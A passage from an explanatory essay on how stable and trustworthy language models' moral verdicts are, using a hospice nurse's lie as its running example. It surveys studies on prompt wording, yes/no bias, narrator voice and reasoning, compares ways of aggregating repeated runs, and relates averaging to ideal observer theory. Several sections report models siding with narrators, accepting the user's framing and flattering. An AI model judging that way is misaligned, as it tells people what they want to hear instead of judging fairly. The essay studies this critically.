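Verdicts also depend on how the prompt is structured. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured prompts on a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten stories. One asked for the verdict before the explanation, another asked for the explanation first, and a third put the instructions in the system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task. Verdicts from different prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. By the reasoning above, two identical runs would disagree on about 5.5% of stories in the full collection,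 so repeated runs might remove a sixth of the disagreement between prompts, or somewhat more.

The comparison overstates the prompt's influence on typical stories, because the sample contained an unusually high share of contested ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva built the sample so that GPT-4.1 gave each of the four verdicts on fault equally often. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other person, and those verdicts were the most stable.

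The models' answers changed even more when the prompt contained only the story, with no instruction to judge. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many answers offered support or practical advice instead. A second model had to sort these answers into the five categories, and two human annotators agreed on only 66% of a sample, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

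Repeated runs are still useful as a warning, because the more a model's verdict on a story varied between identical runs, the more likely it was to flip when the story changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this variation by normalized entropy, which is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when the runs spread evenly over all five verdicts. A seven-to-three split like the nurse's has an entropy of 0.38. At 0.4, their statistical model predicts a flip in 35% to 55% of cases, compared with 15% to 25% at 0.05.

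Disagreement between runs is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of reliability. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but reversed when the point of view changed. *SaGE* (2024), an early measure of moral consistency, also suggested that inconsistency is not just due to chance, because models' consistency did not depend on their sampling settings.

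### Cancelling a known influence

Researchers who know that an irrelevant feature of a question pushes the verdict one way can ask the question in two forms that push it in opposite directions, then average the results. This cancels a known part of the bias, whereas averaging repeated answers to the same form only cancels random scatter around the centre.

Suppose a model's leaning would make it approve of the nurse's lie 60% of the time, but it also has a habit of saying "yes" that makes that answer 20 percentage points more frequent. Asked whether it approves of the lie, it says "yes" 80% of the time. Asked whether it opposes the lie, it says "no" 40% of the time. Both answers express approval, so averaging the two rates gives 60%, which matches the model's leaning. A thousand runs of the first question alone would give a steady rate of about 80%, with the bias still included.

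Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used this arithmetic on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Let p₊ be the rate of approval when "yes" expresses it and p₋ the rate when "no" does. Then:

leaning = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull of the answer word = p₊ − p₋

In the invented example, the leaning is 0.2 and the pull is 0.4, but some real pulls were larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a combined effect of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. Of this, 0.70 came from a pull towards the word "no" and 0.21 from a pull towards the option printed last. Every model showed at least one of these pulls. The effect was largest on dilemmas where the model had no strong leaning, and almost vanished where it had one.

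The answers of smaller and older models also vary with the order of the options. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that reversing the answer options in questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality changed many of the responses. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 28% of the racism items consistently.

Balancing recovers the exact leaning only if the pull is equally strong in both forms. In the curve that Huang fitted, a pull changes the approval rate less near 0% or 100%. A leaning that would produce 73% approval by itself might come out as 95% in one form and 27% in the other. Their average, 61%, is on the right side of 50% but too close to it.

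Balancing also leaves in place any influence the researcher did not think to reverse. GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, appeared almost unbiased when Huang compared yes-or-no questions with their opposites. When Huang labelled the answers A and B instead, the model showed a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative answer, and shuffling the labels and the printed order did not remove this preference.

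An alternative is to remove the yes-or-no choice that causes the trouble. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model classify them. The classified decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings of the same dilemmas, which also involved no yes-or-no choice.

### A story retold in the third person

The order in which "yes" and "no" are printed clearly has no bearing on whether a nurse may lie, but it is harder to say whether the narrator's voice should affect a moral verdict. Retelling the Reddit stories in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, more than any other rewriting. One retelling replaced "I" with "the main person" throughout a story about a gaming chair that an ex had given the narrator.

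There is a good argument that the first-person and third-person versions deserve the same verdict. If keeping the chair was wrong, it was wrong no matter who tells the story, and a judge who is more lenient when the story is about "I" than when it is about "the main person" is partial. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict.

But a first-person account also contains evidence. A careful judge may discount it as one party's testimony, or look for signs of remorse in how the narrator tells it. The third-person version presents the same claims as established facts. The retelling can also change details. In the chair story, "my ex" became "their partner", which might matter to someone deciding who has a claim to the chair. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their retellings can alter how clearly a story conveys intentions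 or how distant the people in it seem, and that both can be morally relevant.

A researcher who averages over the first-person and third-person versions of a question has already made a moral judgment that the narrator's voice should not count. Suppose the model approves 70% of the time when a nurse asks "may I?" and 40% of the time when somebody asks "may a nurse?". If the voice is relevant, the average of 55% mixes the answers to two different questions.

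Even if the choice between first and third person is morally irrelevant, 55% may not be the right correction. Reversing the order of two options puts each in the favoured position once, so the influence of order can cancel. Switching between first and third person doesn't balance the influence in this way. If the model's answers are flattering to people who write "I" but fair to strangers, the third-person answer is better, and averaging the two keeps half of the flattery.

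The added cues raise the same difficulty. One narrator asked whether it was wrong to question a girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When the line "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. The switch might be an overreaction to one sentence or a reasonable response to someone who shows no self-doubt.

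A model can also be too steady. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people and models rated original and reworded versions of moral scenarios. People's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.54, while those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated much more strongly. If the new wording changed what the scenarios meant, as the human ratings suggest, the models should have changed their answers more.

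### Longer reasoning

Models that reason before answering were not much better than ordinary models at keeping their verdicts steady when the presentation changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried four reasoning models on the sample of 1,200 stories, and 19.4% of their verdicts flipped. The ordinary models' verdicts on unaltered stories had differed between structured prompts in 22% to 28% of cases. The two groups contained different models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

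In almost half of the reasoning texts, the model checked or reconsidered its conclusion. When it did so under all three prompts, its verdicts agreed across them only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Different models tended to reconsider on the same stories, which suggests that hard stories cause both the checking and the disagreement. The lower agreement therefore does not show that checking made the verdicts less stable.

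Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a cleaner test. In Madur's experiment, it changed the majority verdict on 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model. Overall agreement between the five models barely changed. On the 21 scenarios that had divided them, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Some models also did very little reasoning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging only 33 tokens.

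In Huang's results, reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's combined effect of 0.91 towards zero by 0.70 and reduced GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirmative answers from 0.42 to 0.22. Both changes are shifts in the centre of the answers rather than reductions in chance variation, and in both cases reasoning reduced the influence of irrelevant features.

### Steadier answers without better judgment

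The clearest evidence that a model can give steady moral answers without judging well comes from a training experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a small Gemma 4 model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had the model argue each one from five ethical perspectives. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs for quality, and the training reinforced the winners.

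The researchers then tested the model on other material. One test reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas. Another used everyday advice posts to measure how often the model sided with the narrator no matter which party told the story, and how often it accepted a questionable framing. In the last test, the model chose the moral of a fable from five possible answers. As an alternative to training, the researchers also gave the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt.

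| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Chooses the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training more than halved the order flips, but the model sided with narrators about as often as before and was slightly worse at understanding fables. Its answers became more decisive, with fewer caveats and more sentences containing "must". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict may adopt the easiest premise available, the one in the user's question. The results with four examples partly fit this explanation. The examples produced the steadiest verdicts and by far the most acceptance of the user's framing, but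 they also made the model side with narrators less.

A model's answers can become steadier without its judgment improving. For example, a model that always agrees with whoever is telling the story will give the same verdict whichever option comes first, and so get a perfect score on the consistency test.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about averaging, because the training changed the model itself. Training could move the centre of the model's answers on every question, for better or worse, whereas averaging identical runs leaves the centre where it was. The drop in accuracy on fables therefore doesn't suggest that averaging would do similar harm. The result is still a reason not to treat fewer order flips as progress towards better verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, once in each setup, and the fable test measures whether a model understands a story's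 lesson, not whether the lesson is true.

### The reasons behind a verdict

Verdicts can agree even when the reasons behind them conflict. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models reason consistently within a single ethical theory. In one of their four scenarios, which is close to the nurse's, a woman with dementia is in her last days. She wakes each morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store.

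Three small models answered three versions of the question for each theory. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic and checked pairs of them for contradictions. When the prompts appealed to duties, seven of the nine pairs of answers about the lie were contradictory (78%, the highest rate the paper reports). Prompts that appealed to consequences produced one contradictory pair out of nine, and prompts about good character produced none.

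The 78% probably overstates the problem. One prompt described the lie as breaking a universal duty to tell the truth, and another described telling the truth as neglecting a duty to protect the vulnerable. A sensible judge might discuss these opposing considerations differently. In the example Nokhiz and colleagues work through, both answers were sympathetic to the lie. They counted as conflicting because one made its rightness depend on motives and consequences and the other on weighing honesty against harm. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so chance may have caused some of the differences. Still, the experiment examined the principles behind the answers, which a count of verdicts leaves out. Ten yes answers about the nurse could rest on principles that would lead to conflicting advice about the next patient.

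### Comparing verdicts with people's

If the target is what most people think, researchers can compare a model's repeated verdicts with it directly. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* for 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, with an average of 32 human judgments each. They asked a model about each dilemma once per human judgment, then compared the share of runs in which the model judged the behaviour acceptable with the share of people who did.

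GPT-4o-mini's share differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points at temperature 1 and 34 points at temperature 0. Every other model also did worse at temperature 0. This is unsurprising because, as with the moderate ratings in the taste studies, more varied answers come closer to those of a divided public even if the model understands the dilemma no better.

The models matched people's judgments well when people agreed with each other and poorly when they disagreed. On the most contested dilemmas, the gap between GPT models and people was about 34 points even at temperature 1, because the models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", on nearly every run. A model's share of yeses is therefore a poor estimate of the share of people who would say yes, even over many runs.

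Part of the gap may arise because the people judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to remove the forum's style. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that such rewriting can change many verdicts.

Russo and colleagues also found that the ten most common values made up 81.6% of all value mentions in the models' explanations, compared with 35.2% in people's. Someone who reads ten runs to find overlooked considerations may therefore see much the same ones repeated. The researchers reduced the average gap to 8 points, from 22 for a mixture of models, by adding values to the prompts that people had raised about similar topics, but this improvement came from human information and not from repetition.

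No published study seems to have compared a model's pooled verdict over repeated runs with its verdict on a single run, judging both by a moral standard from outside the model. Russo and colleagues came closest, but they compared whole sets of answers and did not report how a single run would have scored. Their mixture of models did slightly better than the best individual model (a gap of 22 points against 23), but it combined different models rather than repeated runs of one. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) also pools several models. It mainly uses their own consensus as the standard, and adds a preliminary comparison with human annotators.

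Discussion between models is no substitute for such a test, because it can shift their verdicts in one direction instead of just steadying them. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models that discussed dilemmas until they reached a consensus rated harming somebody for the greater good as more acceptable than models that answered alone did.

A researcher could run the missing test fairly easily on the Reddit dilemmas by checking whether the verdict most runs give matches the human majority more often than a single run's verdict does. Since a model's runs agree on most stories, any difference would have to come from the few on which they split, and people may well be divided on many of those too.

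## Turning many verdicts into one

Most participants in the experiments on the crowd within gave numbers, which are easy to average. A moral verdict is often a choice between options such as "tell the patient" and "keep quiet", which have no mean. Anyone who wants a single answer from ten runs has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts, and different rules can give different answers.

### Four rules for the nurse's question

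When the model answers only yes or no, the seven-to-three split has a mean of 0.7, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the majority vote are both yes. With two options, the median and the majority agree unless there is a tie. Reporting the split means telling the nurse that the model answered yes in seven runs and no in three.

The rules give different results when the runs produce ratings. Suppose ten runs rate the lie on a scale from 0 (clearly wrong) to 100 (clearly permissible) and give 10, 15, 20, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 85 and 90.

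| Rule | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 61 | No run gave a rating between 20 and 70 |
| Median | 77.5 | How low the three low ratings are |
| Majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as yes | Yes | How high or low any rating is, and how close the vote was |
| Reporting the split | Seven ratings from 70 to 90, three from 10 to 20 | Little, but the nurse gets no single answer |

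If the three low ratings had all been 40, the median and the majority vote would not change, but the mean would rise to 68.5. The mean is sensitive to the strength of a verdict because it treats the steps on the scale as equal, so that moving from 10 to 20 is the same moral change as moving from 60 to 70. The median depends only on the order of the ratings. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) therefore uses the median of ten runs for rating scales and the most frequent answer for categories, and reports the mean and standard deviation of the ratings as extra information. The median also resists outliers, though these matter less here than in the marble experiment, because changing one of ten ratings on a 0-to-100 scale can move the mean by at most 10 points.

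With more than two options, the most frequent answer depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Suppose a model answers "no" in four runs, "yes" in three, and "yes, unless the patient asks directly" in three. "No" wins with four votes, but if the researcher counts both kinds of yes together, "yes" wins six to four.

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* combines several models' ratings with a more elaborate rule. It assumes that each dilemma has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, and that each model's ratings scatter around one value for acceptable dilemmas and another for unacceptable ones. An algorithm estimates the probability of each label from the ratings, uses those probabilities to estimate how each model's ratings are distributed, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Models whose ratings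 separate the two labels sharply get more influence. The paper's stated aim is "coherence over correctness", and a model that was right when all the others were wrong could lose influence. This kind of weighting cannot help with ten runs of one model, because they are all draws from the same distribution and none is more reliable than another.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches certainty.

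With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and exactly two are right in 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right in 78.4%. The same method gives these figures for larger groups:

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% | over 99.99% |

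The top row shows the theorem in reverse, where adding votes makes the majority less likely to be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) states that, on science problems, more samples only reinforce the wrong vote if the model's most likely answer is wrong.

The bottom row can't be applied directly to the nurse's question because its 70% is the chance that a run is right, while the nurse's 70% is the chance that a run answers yes. If each run answers yes with probability 0.7, the majority answer is yes 84% of the time with 5 runs and about 98% of the time with 25. If yes is correct, those are also the chances of a correct verdict. If no is correct, each run is right only 30% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right about 2% of the time.

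Without a correct answer to compare against, these calculations show only that voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be the final one. A majority vote over 25 runs would almost always come out yes whether the model says yes 95% of the time or 70% of the time, so the result doesn't show how divided the model was.

The theorem's two conditions are hard to meet together. Voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence or ways of thinking, as a model's runs do. If we consider one question at a time, the runs are independent, but the model must then be right more than half the time on that question, and no model is likely to do this on every question.

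The encyclopedia describes a later theorem that allows for this problem. It assumes that questions on which voters have an 80% chance of being right are at least as common as those on which they have a 20% chance, and likewise for other such pairs. Voting still helps on average, but the majority's accuracy no longer approaches certainty as voters are added. It approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which right and wrong are equally likely.

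Two invented models illustrate this. The first has an 80% chance of being right on each of 70% of the questions and a 20% chance on each of the rest. A single run is right 62% of the time, and a majority vote approaches 70% as runs are added. The second is always right on the easiest 40% of questions and has a 40% chance of being right on each of the rest. A single run is right 64% of the time, slightly more often than the first model's, but a majority vote of 25 runs is right only 49% of the time. Voting makes the second model less accurate because, on most questions, its answers are somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

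Knowing which of these a real model resembles requires an answer key. A standard that a society had constructed could serve as the key, provided it existed before the vote. According to the encyclopedia, the key need not consist of facts independent of all human opinion.

### Positions that no run took

A combined verdict can be worse than any of the verdicts in it. Suppose the model rates the lie 20 in half the runs, because it betrays the patient's trust, and 100 in the other half, because it is plainly kind. The mean is 60, which suggests the lie is mildly acceptable, but the model didn't argue for that in any run. The median is also 60, halfway between the two middle ratings, but one more run of either kind would move it to 20 or 100.

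Averaging can reduce squared error even when the average is certain to be wrong. Suppose half the runs give a rating of 100 and half give 20. If 100 is right, the individual runs have an average squared error of 3,200, while their mean rating of 60 has a squared error of 1,600. For the weight of an ox, a moderate error may well be better than an even chance of a perfect guess or a terrible one. But half the runs might advise the nurse to explain everything and the other half to say nothing alarming. Explaining half of it, which neither group recommended, could leave the patient both frightened and misinformed.

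Majority votes on linked questions can also contradict each other. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and illustrate it with three judges deciding a contract case. In the nurse's case, suppose every run accepts that the lie is permissible if and only if it would spare serious distress and the patient has shown no wish to know the truth.

| | Spares serious distress? | No wish to know? | Lie permissible? |
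|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Run 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Run 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each run is consistent, but the majority verdicts are for each premise and against the conclusion that follows from them. More runs can make this contradiction more likely. If a run has a 60% chance of accepting each premise, independently of the other, only about 36% of runs will accept both. A large set of runs will almost certainly have a majority for each premise and a majority against the conclusion.

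List and Pettit proved that no voting rule meeting three conditions can always avoid the problem. The rule must work for every possible combination of consistent judgments, treat all voters alike, and decide each proposition only from the votes on it, in the same way for every proposition. Any such rule will sometimes produce a set of judgments that leaves a question unsettled, contains a contradiction, or omits something that follows from it.

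Any solution gives up one of these requirements. A researcher could take a vote on each premise and derive the conclusion from the results, which permits the lie, or take a vote only on the conclusion, which forbids it. Both methods are defensible, so the choice between them can decide the nurse's question. The researcher could also adopt all the judgments of one run, and the result would be as consistent as that run. This treats the voters unequally, which matters in a court but hardly matters among runs.

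Another solution is to demand a larger majority. With k linked propositions, List and Pettit accept only judgments that more than (k − 1)/k of the voters share. Fewer than 1/k of the runs then dissent from each accepted judgment, so at least one run must agree with all of them. If that run is consistent, the accepted judgments are consistent too. For the three propositions in the table, a majority must exceed two thirds. None does, so the nurse gets no answer.

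The same thing can happen when runs recommend several actions. Suppose one run advises comforting the patient and calling the family, another advises calling the family and consulting the doctor, and a third advises comforting the patient and consulting the doctor. Each action has a majority, but no run recommends all three. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* avoids such combinations in its main results by taking the complete set of options that most runs chose, and uses the option-by-option majority only as a check.

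### When the stakes differ

A majority vote counts how many runs favour an option and ignores how bad the option would be if those runs were wrong. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider how people should act when they do not know which moral theory is true. They discuss a similar rule, My Favorite Option, which is to do whatever is most likely to be permissible, and reject it because it ignores the stakes. A person might be 51% confident in a theory on which an act is fine and its alternative slightly wrong, and 49% confident in a theory on which the act is gravely wrong and the alternative fine. Under the rule, the person would choose the act because it is more likely to be permissible, but that seems reckless.

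They recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness instead, where the choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the moral reasons for it:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over all theories of (probability of the theory × choiceworthiness of the option according to it)

Suppose the nurse gives 70% probability to a view on which the lie is slightly better than a gentle truth, and 30% to a view on which it is a serious betrayal. If the truth scores 0 on both views and the lie scores 1 on the first and −10 on the second, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3. The nurse should tell the truth, although the view that favors the lie is more than twice as likely. With these probabilities, the lie is better only if the possible wrong is less than about 2.3 times the possible benefit.

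Sometimes the best option is one that no theory ranks first. In an example from the book, one treatment is extremely wrong if a chimpanzee's welfare matters, another is extremely wrong if it does not, and a third is slightly wrong either way. MacAskill and colleagues think that someone evenly divided on whether it matters should choose the third. If each run voted for the treatment that was best by its own reasoning, the third would get no votes.

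The mean of ratings comes closer to this approach than a vote does, if the ratings measure how much better or worse the lie is than the truth. But the mean is also more fragile than a vote. One run's −10 may not mean the same as another's, just as two moral theories may have no common unit. MacAskill and colleagues argue that theories are often comparable and propose other methods for cases where they are not. A theory that hardly anybody believes can also dominate the sum if it assigns enormous stakes to a choice. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human values, calls this a fanatical outcome. Similarly, if 99 runs rate the lie 1 and one run rates it −1,000, the mean is about −9, even though a vote would favor the lie 99 to 1.

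### Is the share of runs a degree of belief?

This calculation used 70% as the probability of a moral view, but 70% was only the share of yeses in the ten runs. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) examines whether such shares reveal a model's degrees of belief. It first argues that the share of yeses depends on the temperature setting, but the model cannot have a different degree of belief at each setting. The software may also exclude unlikely tokens from the draw, which makes the answers look more unanimous.

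The paper suggests avoiding these distortions by using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and excluding no tokens. Even then, according to the paper, no known mechanism would make the share of answers match a degree of belief, and the evidence that models have degrees of belief at all is inconclusive. Asking the model how confident it is does not avoid the problem, because the figure it gives is also a random draw, and the model may only be imitating how people talk.

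Even if models have degrees of belief, the share of runs that give a verdict need not match the model's confidence in it, so a seven-to-three split need not mean 70%. A person who is 70% sure that it will rain, and has to answer yes or no, will say yes every time. A model that leans only moderately toward a verdict could likewise give it in all ten runs.

The share could still be useful as a probability if it matched how often the model was right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 50 answers per question from older GPT models. The more the answers agreed, the more often the majority was right, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. On graduate-level science questions, the majority was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed. Agreement may be weaker evidence still when reasoning is switched on. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors,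 and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that this made a model's separate wrong answers more likely to coincide. Correcting the share would require an answer key, which nobody has for moral questions.

### Sampling widely and reporting the spread

If no single figure can safely represent the runs, one alternative is to show how they differ. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports 300 scores for each item, from −5 to +5, obtained by asking five models twice a day for 30 days. On average, 94% of the scores for a presidential action were within one point of the median, so the median usually represented them well. But for expanded parole and asylum admissions, 54% of the scores were positive, 29% negative and 17% zero. A majority vote would have reduced this split to a positive verdict.

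That total mixes two kinds of disagreement. A split can arise because each model's answers vary between runs or because the models consistently disagree with each other, so a useful report would give each model's answers separately. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) measures the spread of repeated moral answers by their entropy, and finds its four models generally consistent over six runs. But entropy is the same for seven yeses and three noes as for three yeses and seven noes, so a report that gives the entropy should also give the split.

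A proposal called opinion fuzzing also varies the question. A researcher would put it to several models, in many wordings and from the viewpoints of different imagined people, then study what makes the answers change. Twenty wordings, five models and four viewpoints would make 400 requests.

The statistical case for varying the wording is strong. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, distinguishes variance that shrinks with more data from sensitivity to choices such as the prompt, the temperature and the model. Standard confidence intervals don't account for that sensitivity, and they become more misleading as the amount of data grows. If 1,000 runs of one wording give 700 yeses, the usual 95% interval is 67% to 73%, but another wording might give only 500.

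Suppose a model approves of the lie 70% of the time on average over all reasonable wordings, and that its centre varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average noise variance within a wording is then 0.17, and an estimate of the 70% has this variance:

variance of the estimate = (0.04 ÷ number of wordings) + (0.17 ÷ total number of runs)

| How to spend 100 runs | Typical error of the estimate |
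|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 20 percentage points |
| 20 wordings, 5 runs each | 6 percentage points |
| 100 wordings, 1 run each | 5 percentage points |

Using twenty wordings removes most of the error without extra runs. Spreading the runs over 100 wordings removes little more error and makes it impossible to tell whether any particular answer was due to the wording or to chance.

Wide sampling has limits too. Someone must decide whether different wordings, such as first-person and third-person versions of a story, amount to the same question, and that is partly a moral judgment. A model imitating a hospice nurse may not reproduce what hospice nurses think. If different models share a bias, the spread can be narrow and the answer still wrong. Even a careful report of the spread is easy to misread. A nurse told that 70% of the answers favoured the lie might think there is a 70% chance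 that the lie is permissible.

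## Averaging compared with an ideal observer

To correct for moral judgments that shift with mood and circumstance, philosophers have long asked how a matter would look to an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial. On some theories, this judge's reactions settle moral questions. Averaging a model's runs also removes the effects of chance variation, so a defender of averaging might drop the comparison with guesses about an ox's weight and argue that the average approximates an ideal observer's verdict.

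### Hume's fixed viewpoint and Smith's spectator

The idea goes back to two Scottish philosophers of the eighteenth century. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume traces moral approval to sympathy. We approve of a generous character because we share the pleasure of the people who benefit from it. But we feel more sympathy for friends than for strangers, and our feelings also change with "the present disposition of our mind". We may feel more affection for a loyal servant than for Brutus, whom we know only from history books, yet we do not conclude that the servant is the better person. Hume explains that people fix on "some steady and general points of view" and judge from those, whatever their own situation. Otherwise they would constantly contradict one another and could hardly talk about anyone's character.

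Hume's comparison with eyesight suggests that we should correct for our viewpoint rather than average over several. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than it does close up, but we do not call it less beautiful at that distance. We know how distance changes the way faces look, so we work out how this one would look from nearby. Averaging the views from two, ten and twenty paces would make the face seem plainer than it is. Somebody who had only ever seen it from twenty paces would learn nothing by looking a hundred more times from there.

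In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith put an imagined person at the fixed viewpoint. He writes that we examine our own conduct as we suppose a "fair and impartial spectator" would. From his desk, a landscape of woods and mountains seemed no bigger than a small window, and he could judge its true size against the room only by imagining himself at about the same distance from both. Similarly, to compare our interests with somebody else's, we have to see both through the eyes of a third person with no connection to either side.

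Smith's best-known example shows the need for this. A humane European who expected to lose a little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed up China. Asking this person to compare the two misfortunes on many nights would not correct the comparison, because losing the finger would seem worse every time.

### Firth's ideal observer

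In a 1952 article, the American philosopher Roderick Firth based a theory of what moral statements mean on the spectator. By his central definition, to call something right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Ben-Moshe quotes this definition in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. Campbell explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018) that Firth wanted an analysis on which a moral statement means the same thing whoever makes it. If "the lie is wrong" meant only "I disapprove of the lie", two people arguing about the nurse would not contradict each other. On Firth's theory they do, because they make opposite claims about the same observer. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on this ground.

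Firth's observer has six traits:

- It is omniscient about all facts other than ethical ones.
- It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can vividly imagine all those facts, including what an act would be like for everybody it affects.
- It is disinterested, with no particular interests of its own.
- It is dispassionate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes Firth's strong version of this, on which the observer cannot feel any emotions at all.
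- It is consistent, so it reacts to the same act in the same way every time.
- In other respects it is a normal person.

Excluding ethical facts from the observer's knowledge keeps the theory from being circular. Taliaferro (2005) points out in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* that it would be uninformative to say that an act is right if someone who knows every moral fact would approve of it.

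Firth considered adding love and compassion to the ideal observer's traits but decided against it. In a passage that Campbell quotes, Firth suggests that these virtues help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to come with them. Critics reply that an observer without feelings or interests sounds merely indifferent, and that nobody should trust its moral judgment. A theorist can answer them by making the observer compassionate and wise, but each addition brings the definition closer to "somebody who always judges correctly", which is circular and doesn't help people who are not already wise.

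Other philosophers replace the stranger with an improved version of the person who has to decide. On Peter Railton's account, what is good for somebody is what they would want for their actual self if they were fully informed and reasoned without error. Michael Smith similarly holds that people have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do in their actual situation. The improved self gives advice rather than an example to copy. A fully informed nurse would not need a second opinion, but might well tell the actual nurse to get one. (The order in which such an advisor acquires information raises a difficulty of its own, which belongs with extrapolated volition.)

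### The case for the average

The argument for treating an average as an approximation to an ideal observer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Passing moods and accidents of attention distort moral judgment.
2. An ideal observer is free of these distortions.
3. Averaging many judgments cancels them.
4. So the average lies closer to the ideal observer's verdict than a single judgment does.

Hume and Smith both support the first premise, and the second follows from Firth's list. The random draw of tokens affects a language model's runs much as moods would, whether or not the model has anything like moods.

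For ratings on a scale, the conclusion is in a sense provable. If the observer's verdict is the target, it follows from the formula for squared error, which is squared bias plus the noise variance divided by the number of runs.

Unfortunately, the same is true of any verdict. Suppose a model's ratings of the nurse's lie centre on 70 with a standard deviation of 20. An ideal observer would rate it 30, and a flatterer who tells nurses what they hope to hear would rate it 95.

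| Judge | Squared distance, one run | Squared distance, average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer (30) | 1,600 + 400 = 2,000 | 1,600 + 40 = 1,640 |
| Flatterer (95) | 625 + 400 = 1,025 | 625 + 40 = 665 |

Averaging brings the model 360 points closer to both the ideal observer and the flatterer. It would bring the model closer to any other hypothetical judge by the same amount, so the gain does not depend on the observer being ideal. The average would resemble an ideal observer in an interesting way only if averaging corrected the faults that the observer was designed to lack. Kawall (2013) lists the usual ones: false beliefs, missing information, bias in one's own favour and inconsistency.

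### Averaging against Firth's list

Of the ideal observer's traits, averaging comes closest to matching consistency. Two batches of a thousand runs will have almost the same average, just as an ideal observer would give the same verdict on two occasions. But the observer reacts consistently to the act itself, whereas a model's average answer can change with the wording of the act's description.

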